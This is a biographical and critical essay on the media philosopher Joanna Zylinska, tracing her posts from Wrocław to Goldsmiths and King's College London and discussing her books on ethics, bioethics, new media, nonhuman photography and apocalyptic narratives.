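# Joanna Zylinska: the career and work of a media philosopher, from Goldsmiths to King's College London

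## Education, first posts and the early books on ethics and the body

Joanna Zylinska (born 1971) is a Polish-born British media philosopher and artist. She taught for many years at Goldsmiths, University of London, and has been Professor of Media Philosophy + Critical Digital Practice at King's College London since 2021. Media philosophy is the philosophical study of how media and technologies shape perception, knowledge and what it is to be human. According to her King's staff profile, *Joanna Zylinska*, her main concern is the constitution of the human "as both a species and a historical subject". Her answer, in brief, is that people became what they are together with their tools, languages, stories and media.

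She has written nine books, one of them with Sarah Kember, a colleague at Goldsmiths. Her known posts and authored books, by date:

| Date | Post or book |
|---|---|
| Date unknown | Lecturer, University of Wrocław |
| 2001 | *On Spiders, Cyborgs and Being Scared* |
| 2005 | *The Ethics of Cultural Studies* |
| Before 2007 | Joins Goldsmiths; later Professor of New Media and Communications there |
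| 2009 | *Bioethics in the Age of New Media* |
| 2012 | *Life after New Media* (with Sarah Kember) |
| 2014 | *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* |
| 2017 | *Nonhuman Photography* |
| 2017–2020 | Co-Head, Department of Media, Communications and Cultural Studies, Goldsmiths |
| 2018 | *The End of Man* |
| 2020 | *AI Art* |
| 2021 to now | Professor of Media Philosophy + Critical Digital Practice, King's College London |
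| 2023 | *The Perception Machine* |
| Dates unknown | Visiting posts at Shandong University, the University of Minnesota and McGill University |

### From Wrocław to Goldsmiths

Zylinska grew up in Poland, took her doctorate at the University of Wrocław and lectured there. She moved to Britain during her graduate studies.

Neither the King's profile nor Zylinska's own website mentions the subject of her doctorate, any British post before Goldsmiths, or the year she arrived there. In an interview with the photography magazine 1000 Words, *Writer Conversations #3*, she recalls that she had taught digital media at Goldsmiths for many years when she enrolled on a photography degree in 2007, so she joined well before then.

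Her early books belong to cultural studies, a field that treats everyday culture (pop music, tabloid newspapers, television, youth fashions) as a place where people gain, keep and lose power. The field took shape in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, at a research centre in Birmingham where Stuart Hall and colleagues borrowed from sociology, literary criticism and Marxist theory. It was openly political, and its practitioners wanted to change the society they described. Zylinska brought to the field the work of two French philosophers, Emmanuel Levinas and Jacques Derrida, whose writing on ethics starts from "the other", meaning whoever or whatever is different from me and stays different however well I think I understand it.

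In the same interview she places her work within critical posthumanism, the view that "the human" is a historical idea that excluded many people, and that humans are formed together with technologies and other species. She wants to rewrite the idea of the human without the violence that, in her view, humanism carried with it. Despite the position's name, she told 1000 Words that it does not mean "any straightforward overcoming of the human", which she doubts is possible. The interview, and so the label, dates from her time at King's, long after the early books, but she was concerned from the start with who or what the word "human" leaves out.

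### The sublime and the altered body

Eighteenth-century philosophers used "the sublime" for the mixture of fear and delight that people feel before something overwhelming, such as a storm at sea or a mountain range. Edmund Burke and Immanuel Kant both thought that people could feel this delight only from a position of safety, since someone drowning in the storm would not enjoy it. In Kant's account, the spectator's imagination first fails because the thing is too large or too strong to take in. The spectator then notices that they can still grasp through reason what they cannot picture, takes pleasure in that power, and ends up feeling superior to the alien thing they encountered.

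In her first book, *On Spiders, Cyborgs and Being Scared* (2001), Zylinska questions the tradition of the sublime from the perspective of feminist theory. She argues that what usually counts as aesthetics is more productively thought of as ethics. This shifts the question from what an overwhelming thing does for the person watching to how that person should respond to it.

Zylinska draws on Hélène Cixous and Luce Irigaray, French writers who argued that philosophy had described sexual difference only from the male side, and on Judith Butler, who treats gender as something people produce through repeated acts. Her argument is easiest to follow through one of the artists she discusses, the French performer Orlan, who in the early 1990s had surgeons operate on her face in front of cameras and called the work "carnal art". Viewers of the footage will feel some of the horrified fascination that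 Burke described. But Orlan is awake on the operating table, reading aloud to the audience, and a spectator who only savours the shudder misses that a person, unlike a mountain, is owed a response.

It is not clear that the ethics needs the sublime, since one can owe a stranger attention without being frightened of them. The best reason for keeping fear in the account is probably in the book's title. Many people recoil from spiders and cyborgs, and a demand to respond well matters most where the first impulse is to back away.

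Zylinska returned to Orlan a year later in *The Cyborg Experiments* (2002), a collection of essays that she edited and that therefore does not count among the nine. A cyborg is part organism and part machine. The book's other main figure is Stelarc, an Australian performance artist who has worn a robotic third hand on stage and declared the human body obsolete. Zylinska titled her introduction "Extending McLuhan into the New Media Age", after Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who described media as extensions of the human body and senses.

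In describing the collection, the publisher asks several questions, including whether the body has become obsolete and whether "we" have always been cyborgs. These ideas conflict, because technology can't have recently overtaken a purely natural body if there never was one. Zylinska's later account of humans and tools emerging together is much closer to the idea that people have always been cyborgs.

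Zylinska and the media theorist Gary Hall interviewed Stelarc for the volume. In a line that opens the essay *Stelarc and the Body*, he dismisses a difficulty by saying that it arises only for people who maintain "very distinct boundaries", which he does not. He also told them that the more he performs, the less he thinks he has a mind of his own. RealTime, an Australian arts magazine, warns that Stelarc's commentary is itself a kind of performance. That seems right, so his remark about his mind is poor evidence about minds, whatever its value as provocation.

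The chapter *Stelarc and Orlan in the Middle Ages* usefully qualifies the talk of novelty. It identifies several layers of history in the two artists' work: contemporary media themes, statements that go back to Descartes's division of mind from body, and features it calls "distinctly medieval". The link to Descartes weakens the claim of novelty most, because calling the body obsolete requires imagining a self that could do without it, which is a seventeenth-century idea.

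### Rap, guns and the listening eye

In *The Ethics of Cultural Studies* (2005), the others Zylinska writes about are mostly people with much less control over how the public sees them: asylum seekers, the victims of a wartime massacre, and young black men in British cities. The publisher billed the book as "an ethical manifesto". Zylinska had already set out its central argument in the article *Guns n' Rappers* (2004), which examines a single case.

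Zylinska argues that, within weeks of a shooting in Birmingham, politicians and journalists had reduced complex social and economic problems to one label, "black-on-black crime". Two teenagers, Charlene Ellis and Latisha Shakespeare, died in the shooting, outside a New Year party at a hairdresser's on 2 January 2003. The Home Secretary, David Blunkett, said that some rap lyrics appalled him. Another minister, Kim Howells, partly blamed So Solid Crew, a London garage collective.

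Sociologists call this a moral panic. Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a study of seaside fights between two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Somebody names a group as a threat to shared values, the press amplifies it, and officials and experts respond to the alarm. Cohen called the targeted group a "folk devil". In 1978 Hall and his colleagues applied the idea to the alarm about "mugging" in Britain in 1972 and 1973. They found no considerable rise in recorded crimes to match the reaction, and they read the panic as a way for those in power to keep their authority during a crisis.

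Zylinska admires both books but objects that Cohen and Hall rely on an ethics they do not acknowledge. She argues that a critic who only describes how power works has no grounds for preferring one arrangement to another. Following the philosopher Simon Critchley, she adds that without some ethical commitment, such an analysis would have to give fascism and democracy equal value. Cohen and Hall clearly do have a preference, since they want to expose an injustice. Yet Cohen presents that commitment as sociological method, and Zylinska finds "something rather unethical, I dare say, about his disavowal of ethics".

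Her own ethics starts with Levinas, for whom the other person makes a demand on someone before they have chosen any rule or joined any institution. Morality, with its courts and codes, comes later, as a fixed form of that first exposure. From Derrida she takes the idea that a judge who merely applies the law carries out a programme without deciding anything. A just decision has to use the law and also reinvent it for the case at hand. Zylinska departs from Levinas on one point, his account of a passage from ethics to politics. Following Derrida, she thinks the tension between the two never resolves.

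Zylinska borrows Levinas's phrase "the listening eye" to describe a way of attending to people without deciding in advance what they are. Her example is a BBC journalist who, by his own account, spoke in "clipped tones", and who asked So Solid Crew whether mainstream success was pulling them away from their roots. Zylinska finds signs of imperial history in the question, along with private schooling and a wish to keep money out of the ghetto. This reads a lot into one sentence from a man she concedes may have meant well, and she offers no evidence of what he intended. Her more modest point, that the question presupposed where the group belonged, still holds. She makes a similar criticism of her own field, arguing that researchers who write about "hip-hop fans" or "young black youths" partly create the groups they claim to find.

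Zylinska's approach to ethics runs into difficulty when somebody needs a verdict. Cohen had worried about critics who condemn sexism in middle-class culture but excuse it in a subculture. Zylinska declines to say what should be done about misogynist words in rap, because one would first have to study the particular subculture, its forms of protest and the history of the words. She expects readers to call this procrastination, and replies that a ready-made answer would only be another morality fixed in advance.

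A reviewer of the 2005 book made roughly this objection, most forcefully about immigration. Zylinska considers the idea of burning all passports and opening all borders, but declines to recommend it. The reviewer thought this fruitful for academics but of little use to policymakers. He also took offence at her description of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a kind of gift to the West, which he read as a claim of moral equivalence between the attackers and the attacked. He was more favourable about her chapter on Jedwabne, the Polish town where villagers murdered their Jewish neighbours during the Second World War, and on how the belated exposure of that crime affected Polish ideas of national identity.

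The charge about the "gift" is weaker than it sounds. Derrida uses the word for something that arrives outside any exchange and upsets the person who receives it, and Zylinska herself calls this gift scandalous and unwanted. It was still a reckless word to choose. The charge about policy is harder to answer. Staying vigilant about one's own prejudices is good advice, but it doesn't help a border official with two applicants and one afternoon decide which of them to admit.

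### Rabbits, makeovers and machines

The 2005 book ends with cloned and engineered animals, and four years later Zylinska published a whole book on the subject. Bioethics usually means moral philosophy applied to medicine and the life sciences, and its typical disputes are over abortion, genetic screening or compulsory vaccination. In *Bioethics in the Age of New Media* (2009), Zylinska argues that digital technology and new media are changing the notion of life, and that this change now matters more than any of those disputes.

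The publisher's summary, which dusan (2009) reposted in *Joanna Zylinska* on the Monoskop library site, describes three cases: a television makeover show whose participants have plastic surgery, the reduction of the body to genetic code, and "bioart" (art that uses living material). The makeover show explains why a media scholar would take up bioethics, because far more people get their idea of a good body from television than from a hospital ethics committee. It also contrasts with the work of Orlan, who used the same surgical techniques to disturb the standards of beauty that such programmes promote.

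The most vivid example comes from bioart. In 2000 the artist Eduardo Kac presented a rabbit that glowed green under blue light because scientists had given it a gene derived from a jellyfish. A conventional bioethicist would ask whether the procedure hurt the animal and whether an artwork could justify it. Those are good questions, but someone who asks only them treats the rabbit as a familiar thing that somebody has altered, and overlooks the strange fact that people have made a new kind of creature and now have to live alongside it. Zylinska wants an ethics that begins from that relationship. She calls for a bioethics that covers the kinship of humans, animals and machines. It would be nonsystemic, meaning that it does not deduce its answers from a fixed set of principles, and nonhierarchical, meaning that it does not put humans at the top by default.

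Zylinska's book on bioethics clearly draws on her earlier books. A review in a Cambridge University Press journal, *Bioethics in the Age of New Media, by Joanna Zylinska* (2011), highlights a passage she quotes from Derrida's *Of Hospitality*, a text about what a host owes to a stranger. The stranger, who was an asylum seeker in her 2005 work, may be a rabbit in the bioethics book.

The reviewer's complaint about the 2005 book applies here with even more force, because bioethics exists largely to settle conflicts. In deciding on compulsory vaccination, for example, a health ministry has to weigh one person's refusal against another person's risk of infection, and it needs some ranking of claims to do so. An ethics without system or hierarchy can help officials listen better to the person who refuses, but it gives them no basis for deciding when to overrule that person.

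Machines are even harder to fit into Levinas's ethics. He tied the ethical demand to the human face, and extending it even to animals takes some argument, though animals can at least suffer. For machines, Zylinska draws on a third French philosopher, Bernard Stiegler, who held that humans and their tools came into being together. If he was right, that is a good reason to stop seeing technology as foreign to human nature. It is a weaker reason to think that anyone has duties to a machine, since early humans may have become human partly by working flint without owing the flint anything.

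## Goldsmiths to 2017: new media, open access and photography

In 2007, while working on her bioethics book, Zylinska began a practice-based master's in photography at the University of Westminster, a course in which students make pictures as well as study them. She told 1000 Words that she did it "a little bit in secret" because she had always practised photography on the side and kept it out of her academic work. She graduated in 2009, the year the book came out. Zawojski (2022) points out in *The Invisible World of Images* that her move from theory to practice reverses the usual order in new media art, where artists make work first and then turn to theory to explain it.

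Zylinska says the degree "changed everything". She began to put her own photographs into her philosophical books, changed the way she wrote, and came to see photography as a key medium of the age. She often starts with a photographic project and works out part of the argument from it, because she does not want the pictures to illustrate an argument already complete in words. This is hard to achieve, and a reader could probably follow most of her arguments without the pictures. Zawojski, who admires her theory, finds the artistic value of some of the projects debatable.

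### Mediation and the cut

Her main collaborator in these years was Sarah Kember, Professor of New Technologies of Communications at Goldsmiths. According to her Goldsmiths staff page, *Professor Sarah Kember*, Kember has written on artificial life, feminism and digital imaging, and has published a novel. Kember and Zylinska (2008) wrote *Creative media*, which they called a "live essay", in two voices and opened it with a photograph by Zylinska. Their later full-length book takes a similar approach, mixing theory with Kember's fiction and Zylinska's pictures.

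In *Life after New Media*, Kember and Zylinska (2012) want scholars to stop treating new media as a set of separate objects, such as the computer, the mobile phone and the e-book reader. They prefer to speak of mediation, the continuing process in which humans and technologies form each other. Part of their case is that "new" is a poor label. The sociologist Kim Toffoletti explains in a review titled *Life After New Media* that manufacturers replace gadgets so quickly that nobody can say what counts as new.

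The larger reason concerns cause and effect. Toffoletti begins with the familiar worry that smartphones at the dinner table are spoiling family life. Asking what the phone does to the family assumes that the family was complete before the phone arrived, and Kember and Zylinska deny that it ever was. They use "mediation" to mean a process through which the parties take shape, whereas in everyday English a mediator goes between parties who already exist. They rely here on Stiegler, as Zylinska had in her work on bioethics.

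One chapter applies the idea to two events, the launch of the Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator near Geneva) and the credit crunch. According to Ruiz (2013), in another review titled *Life After New Media*, the claim is that mediation helps to create both the material events and what people know about them. The run on the British bank Northern Rock fits this well. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the bank had asked for emergency support. Savers queued the next morning to withdraw their money, the withdrawals deepened the bank's trouble, and pictures of the queues brought more savers. It makes little sense to separate the crisis from its coverage. Still, the coverage did not cause all of it, since the bank had depended on short-term loans that dried up before any reporter mentioned them.

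Some scholars doubt that this is much of an advance. *‘Media Events’ Reconsidered* uses Kember and Zylinska's chapter as its example of a "performative" approach, in which coverage helps bring about what it covers, and argues that such accounts add very little to older theories. That's hard to dispute in the case of the bank run, which the sociologist Robert Merton used in 1948 to explain what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

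The book is more original on what it calls the "cut", an idea that grows out of a disagreement with the French philosopher Henri Bergson. Bergson held that reality is duration, a continuous flow that the intellect chops into pieces. He argued that the mind takes snapshots of a moving world and strings them together like a film projector, and so misses the movement. Kember and Zylinska accept that reality is a continuous flow but defend the snapshot.

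In *The Creative Power of Nonhuman Photography*, Zylinska (2015) argues that a creature with limited senses cannot take in everything, so it has to carve something out of the flow to make sense of it, and that we can recognise a process only against some pause or interruption. A photograph is one such cut. It holds part of the flow still for a while but remains within it. A picture of a running child, for example, stops the run, but the picture itself keeps changing and circulating as people crop it, send it to grandparents and find it again in a drawer. In her view, Bergson was mistaken about photography, not about time, because he thought of photographs only as finished stills.

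This also puts her at odds with Roland Barthes, whose *Camera Lucida* (1980) tied photography to mourning because every portrait shows somebody who is going to die or already has. Zylinska calls photography a practice of life. She admires Barthes's other writing, but told 1000 Words that her ideal author would be the Barthes of *A Lover's Discourse* and "not, for the love of God," the Barthes of *Camera Lucida*. Oscar, in *The vital matter of photography*, finds the line between a living cut and a deadly memento tenuous, and suggests that the two views need not exclude each other. That seems right, since the same unchanged print can be part of a family's everyday conversation one year and a relic the next.

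A cut also leaves things out, and for Kember and Zylinska that makes it an ethical matter. In the manifesto at the end of their book, they ask readers to acknowledge the cuts they make. Following the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, they add that these "cut both ways", meaning that a cut also changes whoever makes it. In *The Liberation of the I/Eye*, a lecture at King's, Zylinska connected this with "good violence", a phrase she found in Levinas. She argued that any dealing with another person does them some violence, and that the task is to work out how to do less. A photographer who crops a bystander out of a picture makes a small decision of this kind, while the surgeons in the book's chapter on cosmetic surgery and face transplants make much larger ones.

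### Open access

If a book is also a cut in a longer exchange of ideas, there is a reason besides price to leave it open. Zylinska began working in open access, publishing that anyone may read for free, well before she had this theory to explain it. With Gary Hall, who had interviewed Stelarc with her, she co-edited *Culture Machine*, an online journal of culture and theory. A post for the journal's fifteenth anniversary, *Mediating ‘Life After Death of the Text’ by Johan Fornas*, dates its first volume to 1999, when most humanities scholars still thought of journals as printed.

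Hall, Zylinska and the cultural theorist Clare Birchall then edited *Living Books about Life*, a series on subjects shared by the humanities and the sciences. It was funded by Jisc, which supports digital technology in British universities. Each volume's editor gathered scientific articles that were already free to read and wrote an introduction to them. The books were "living" because readers could keep adding to them. Wikipedia's date of 2014 for the series is too late, since Kember's Goldsmiths page lists her contribution, *Astrobiology and the Search for Life on Mars*, as published in 2011 by Open Humanities Press, an open-access publisher that Hall had helped to found.

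The *Photomediations* projects, which combined photography and open publishing, grew out of an online gallery that Zylinska curated as a sister to *Culture Machine*. *Photomediations: An Open Book* (2015) is a website built from more than two hundred photographs in open collections, and was part of a programme funded by the European Commission. *Photomediations* (Kuc and Zylinska, 2016) is a reader of twenty essays that anyone can download. The title joins "photomedia" to "mediation". In her introduction, Zylinska argues that cheap storage and fast connections have changed what a photograph is, and that people now treat photographs less as single objects to look at than as "data flows to be dipped or cut into occasionally".

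Zylinska also published with MIT Press, which sold *Life after New Media* and *Nonhuman Photography* as ordinary books, the second at $35. Readers therefore had to pay for the fullest statements of the theory behind her free books.

### Lem, Mexico City and a minimal ethics

In 2013 the University of Minnesota Press published Zylinska's English translation of *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 philosophical treatise by Stanisław Lem, the Polish author of the science-fiction novel *Solaris*. Lem compares biological and technological evolution and asks how far people might one day direct both. The book probably appealed to Zylinska because it treated technology as part of natural history, almost fifty years before *Life after New Media*. She lists Lem among the writers who showed her the way "with words and concepts".

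The same year, she was artistic director of Transitio_MX05 in Mexico City, which 1000 Words describes as Latin America's biggest new media festival. She gave it the theme "Biomediations", which includes the living body in the process she and Kember had described.

*Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* (2014) extends her ethics to a much larger scale. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity alters the whole planet. Zylinska starts from the fact that humans are changing the climate and the rocks, yet they do not decide most of what happens in the world, from earthquakes to the wind. It is also unclear who "we" are when people say that "we" have changed the planet. She argues that humans are still responsible in a way that nothing else is, because it is up to them to face what is happening and give an account of it.

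The ethics is minimal because it goes little further than that. In her 2015 essay Zylinska describes this book and two earlier ones as steps towards a "non-prescriptive, non-moralistic, content-free ethics". The book's title echoes Theodor Adorno's *Minima Moralia*, a book of short reflections on damaged life. Zawojski reports her view that ethics should come before political action and shape it. That order is reasonable, but the old complaint about policy applies here too. On this account, a rice farmer in Bangladesh and an oil executive in Houston are both responsible, but there is no way to determine how much more the executive owes.

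Zylinska made twelve black-and-white photographs, *Topia daedala*, to run alongside the text. She worked from both sides of a window and laid the clouds outside over small sculptural arrangements inside. Another theme of the series is plastic, both as a building material and as rubbish. She calls the effect of the photographs a "micro-sublime", a smaller version of the sublime that Burke and Kant associated with scenes such as storms at sea. The sublime was also the subject of her first book.

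### Photographs that are not of, by or for humans

Zylinska's Westminster degree led to *Nonhuman Photography* (2017). She defines the book's subject as photographs that are not of, by or for the human. A picture of an empty desert is not of humans, a traffic camera's pictures are not taken by them, and a QR code is for a machine to read. She also argues that every photograph has something nonhuman in it, including those that people take of each other.

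Her argument for this begins with habit. Someone who photographs a couple in front of the Taj Mahal often reacts too quickly to make a conscious decision, and takes a kind of picture they have seen many times. The Czech-born philosopher Vilém Flusser wrote that weddings conform to a photographic programme. The photographer has chosen to bring a camera, but much of the picture comes from the camera's settings and from a stock of existing images.

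She finds stronger evidence in the earliest surviving photograph. In 1826 or 1827 Nicéphore Niépce put a camera obscura, a dark box with a small opening, at an upper window of his house in France. Inside was a pewter plate coated with a kind of asphalt that hardens in light. After about eight hours he washed the plate with lavender oil and petroleum, which left a faint view of the buildings outside. The sun had crossed the sky during those hours, so the picture shows sunlight on both the left and the right of the yard at once. Zylinska takes up the art historian Bill Anthes's observation that no human eye could have seen this scene.

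The example is good, though it proves a little less than Zylinska wants. It shows that a camera does not copy human sight. But Niépce still chose the window, and only a person who knows how shadows fall will notice anything odd.

Zylinska is less alarmed by photography without people than some other writers have been. The theorist John Tagg wrote in 2008 about the cameras that enforce London's congestion charge, where number plates pass from machine to machine and nobody need look at a picture until an unpaid charge reaches court. He called this photography mindless and feared a new enslavement to machines. Zylinska shares some of his worry about surveillance, but replies that to blame photography for what its users do "is to misidentify the enemy". She reserves the word "inhumane" for cruel or careless uses, and argues that a nonhuman view can also do people good by reminding them that theirs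 is not the only one. One of her examples is *Encounters*, for which the Canadian artist Véronique Ducharme left automatic hunting cameras in the forests of Quebec for a year. Animals, sunrise and wind triggered the cameras, and Ducharme showed the blacked-out and overexposed frames along with the rest.

In the book, Zylinska also describes photography as a recent form of "impressioning", the making of marks on surfaces, which went on for millions of years before there were cameras or people. Fossils and suntans are both impressions of this kind. Elizabeth Kessler, writing in caa.reviews, called the argument about fossils "a sweeping claim", but she also thought it offered a new approach, because it moves attention from what photographs show to what a photograph is.

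The suntan is a better example than the fossil. Light darkens a sensitive surface, and a watch strap leaves a pale outline much as a leaf does on photographic paper. Most fossils form in the dark, after sediment has buried an animal and minerals have begun to replace its tissues. Zylinska connects fossils to light by pointing out that the sun sustains all life on Earth. That is true, but by the same reasoning nearly everything, including coal, would count as a photograph.

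### The camera round her neck

While writing about nonhuman vision, Zylinska wore an automatic camera for two years. The project, *Active Perceptual Systems* (2014–16), is named after a phrase by Donna Haraway, an American theorist of science who argued that all eyes, living or mechanical, actively organise what they see. The camera, an Autographer, hangs around the neck. Zylinska explained in her lecture that its makers first intended it for people with Alzheimer's disease and later sold it as a gadget. An algorithm decides when to take a picture, but it responds to the wearer's movements, so her body, though not her eye, influenced the result. She took the camera to London's tourist sights, beaches, swimming pools and birthday parties, all places where people usually take the same few photographs. She also wore it during the lecture and told the audience that it had been photographing them.

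Afterwards she chose among the pictures, which raises the question of whether the artist had become an editor. She doesn't see editing as a demotion. In *In Conversation*, she told Pacovsky that every view of the Eiffel Tower repeats one somebody has already taken, just as "I love you" repeats a line from countless books and films, and people can still mean it. Perhaps editing is the only job left, and the question is then how to do it well.

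The selection does bring back a trained human eye at the end, as Zylinska would readily admit. In *Rob Coley on Nonhuman Photography by Joanna Zylinska*, Coley considers the book one of the most significant on photography this century, but he has a more general criticism of the works in it. Zylinska calls for images that disturb people's sense of what is natural, yet she relies on examples that any regular visitor to contemporary art galleries will recognise. He thinks her wish to associate photography with life makes the nonhuman world more reassuring than it ought to be.

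Whether all this is photography remains an open question. Ana Peraica, in Leonardo's *Review of Nonhuman Photography*, welcomed the wide definition because it allows photography to record life on the planet as well as serve human memory. Zawojski is less sure, and repeatedly asks whether the output of seeing machines would be better called digital images. A file that one machine makes for another, with data about its origin and links, may never appear to anyone as a picture. He adds that much nonhuman photography bears a human trace because people designed these machines.

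Zylinska has several reasons for keeping the word. She told Pacovsky that people who hold up a phone still say they are taking a photo, and that the phone still captures light, even though software now processes every shot. People also still trust photographs as evidence. Border guards check faces against them, and young people who know how easy it is to fake an image still say "Pics or it didn't happen". Dropping the word would mean losing sight of this trust, which still matters. She has also called the idea of nonhuman photography a provocation and a "serious joke". When a member of her lecture audience objected that nobody used to think of microscopes as nonhuman, she answered that her term opposes humanism, not human beings.

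These are good reasons for calling a phone picture or a traffic camera image a photograph. They are much weaker reasons for calling the fossils photographs, because people don't regard fossils as photographs or present them at border checks.

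## Goldsmiths, 2017 to 2021: stories of human extinction and AI art

Zylinska was Co-Head of the Department of Media, Communications and Cultural Studies at Goldsmiths from 2017 to 2020. In her first year in the post she wrote *The End of Man* (2018), a short polemic, free to read online, about people who predict the end of humanity. In it she leaves aside the more philosophical approach of *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* and looks at popular science, company presentations and politics. The title refers both to the extinction of the species and to the decline of what she calls the White Christian Man as the main character of history, a decline she regards as an opportunity.

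### Ruin and rescue

Zylinska argues that much writing about the Anthropocene keeps the sequence of events in the Book of Revelation but puts technology in God's place. She calls this an "apocalypse habit", a phrase she takes from the theologian Catherine Keller. In Revelation, the sun turns black, the stars fall, and rich and poor hide together among the rocks. Then a New Jerusalem comes down from heaven, with a river of life.

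To explain where the habit comes from, Zylinska draws on Wojciech Załuski, a Polish Catholic philosopher whose faith in spiritual progress she does not share. He holds that early humans felt so much a part of nature that a death seemed a small interruption in the life around it. Once people thought of themselves as separate individuals, they knew they would die but could not accept it, and Christianity offered them eternal life. Zylinska says people are now offered a better body or another planet.

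Mark Lynas, a British journalist who once destroyed genetically modified crops and later changed his mind about them, argues in *The God Species* that humans should manage the planet deliberately. He opens by retelling, in the style of Genesis, how the geneticist Craig Venter's laboratory made a synthetic genome that began to reproduce in 2010. Lynas credits humans with God's power to create life, but Zylinska points out that Venter's team put the genome into an existing bacterial cell after removing the cell's own DNA.

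In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari reports on inventors and investors who treat death as a technical fault. One of them is Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with superintelligent machines. *The End of Man* therefore discusses AI mainly as a promised rescue, and hardly at all as something that could kill people. Zylinska grants that Harari is sometimes ironic about these ambitions, but objects that he still treats the human being as something engineers could improve separately from the people, microbes and machines it depends on.

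Elon Musk told a congress in Mexico in 2016 that humanity had to spread beyond Earth or eventually die out. He wanted a colony of a million people on Mars and hoped to start in 2022, but no flights left for Mars that year.

Zylinska treats the simulation argument as a way of escaping without the journey. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can simulate their ancestors in detail, those that survive hardly ever do so, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. She calls this a "credo", though Bostrom does not say which of the three to believe. Her better objection is to his premise that the same processes could run in any suitable material. She holds that life belongs to a whole organism and cannot be moved from one body to another. But Bostrom needs the premise only for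 minds, which is a narrower claim than one about life.

### Walls

People who cannot upgrade themselves or leave can still wall themselves off. Lem used the word "encystment" for a civilisation sealing itself inside an artificial world when it receives more information than it can handle. Zylinska applies the term to the politics of 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. She sees the same fear of an ending in the anti-immigration parties of Poland, Hungary and Austria, and most openly in members of an American far-right party who told a journalist about the "looming extinction of the white race".

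This is the weakest part of the book. Zylinska suggests that talk of the Anthropocene has fed white supremacy, and that populism is a response, perhaps an unwitting one, to the planetary crisis. But the word "Anthropocene" became widely known only after 2000, and her examples of populism include Austria's Freedom Party from 1986 and Carlos Menem's Argentina from 1989. Her most vivid evidence is a line about white people "melting away like the icecaps", but the journalist made that comparison, not the men he interviewed. She does show that the stories are similar, but people can tell similar stories for unrelated reasons.

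What troubles her in all of them is that "humanity" acts as if it were one person. Everyone has ruined the planet together, a few exceptional men will save it, and the economy that caused the trouble carries on much as before. She titles one chapter "Men Repair the World for Me", after Rebecca Solnit's essay about a man at a party who lectured her on a book she had written herself. Zylinska notes that in 2014 the working group on the Anthropocene listed 29 scientists, only one of them a woman. (Geologists rejected the proposed epoch in 2024, though the word has survived.)

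Even so, she says she minds the tone of these stories more than the sex of the people telling them. Her claim is credible because she is just as hard on Hanna Rosin, the American journalist who argued in "The End of Men" that the modern economy suits women better. Zylinska replies that Rosin treats political decisions about work and pay as if they were natural selection. She also writes with sympathy about men who have lost their jobs or killed themselves.

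### Mushrooms and good-enough worlds

Zylinska calls her alternative a feminist counterapocalypse. It is partly a parody, in which Armageddon comes only for the White Man, but its serious argument starts from precarity, a life without any promise of stability. In *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, the anthropologist Anna Tsing follows the matsutake, a mushroom considered a delicacy in Japan, to the forests of Oregon. The pickers there are South East Asian immigrants and white Americans who have left regular employment, by choice or otherwise. Tsing argues that their insecurity is becoming the ordinary condition of life, for people and for other species. She also thinks that living things survive by collaborating with others that change them.

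Zylinska combines this with Levinas's idea that another person's vulnerability makes a demand on us. If we already consist partly of others, including the microbes in our guts, we can't choose whether to be involved with them, only how to respond. She insists that this responsibility belongs to humans, who gain nothing by pretending to think like another animal, such as a bat. Following Tsing, she hopes for "good-enough" worlds that people keep revising, where living things will still come into conflict.

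Zylinska gives no instructions, which brings back the old complaint about policy. Axel Rivera raised it with her in *El fin del hombre* (2025), a conversation between Zylinska and the Mexican study group Grupo de Estudios sobre lo Inconsciente, published in Debate Feminista. He asked how an ethics of vulnerability was supposed to reach politics. She answered that real change happens in public policy and that ethics only opens a horizon of justice beforehand, which is a more modest and more defensible claim than some readers have attributed to her. She said she did not want to draw up a list of principles because only a few postgraduates and a study group would be interested.

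Rivera also suggested that populism of any political kind is a masculinist story, in which "the people" rise up and build a better world. Zylinska agreed, at least where populism claims to answer everything. She described the book as a search for a tone that was not hysterical, melancholy or arrogant. A sympathetic reading in the Spanish translation, *El fin del hombre* (Ediciones Mimesis, 2022), similarly treats the counterapocalypse as a way of questioning point of view and scale, without ethical formulas.

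The companion film, *Exit Man* (2017), is a sequence of still photographs with a voiceover that Zylinska adapted from the book. Most of the pictures come from her own collection, which she calls a "local museum of the Anthropocene", and she added some archival images. She made the film partly because she distrusts the usual pictures of climate change, such as polar bears on shrinking ice and oil spills seen from the air. She thinks they turn a disaster into something to look at, whereas people already breathe and taste the Anthropocene every day.

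In *Interview with Benedetta Milani* (2026), Zylinska says that people now talk of collapse rather than apocalypse, and that the new word sounds more sober but presents the future as just as settled. Her new film, */collapse*, draws on the Reddit forum of that name and leaves the story without an ending.

### Whether the danger is real

Stephen Hawking wanted humans to settle in space because he feared nuclear war and engineered viruses. Zylinska answers him with a study by the sociologist Hélène Mialet, who showed how many nurses, assistants and machines it took to produce his public image as a solitary genius. This is a good reply to the myth of the genius, but it doesn't bear on the likelihood of nuclear war, because a danger can be real even if the person announcing it has a vain or self-serving reason.

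Zylinska does not deny the dangers. She writes of a planetary emergency that is already happening and that hits some regions harder than others. Her subject is how people respond to the alarm, and she has a point. Hawking could be right about nuclear war and Mars could still be a poor answer to it, because even if Musk got his colony, about eight billion people would still be on Earth.

She also thinks that apocalyptic stories leave people unable to act. In *Eco-Thoughts*, an interview in The Believer, she calls them "disabling" because they let viewers wallow in catastrophe from a distance. Her example is the novelist Jonathan Franzen's essay urging people to admit that they can't prevent a climate apocalypse. She is probably right about stories like Franzen's, which start from the premise that it is too late, but less so about others. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*,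 a 1983 television film about nuclear war, left him greatly depressed, and four years later he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. The film was hardly the main cause of the treaty, but it does not seem to have made him less able to act.

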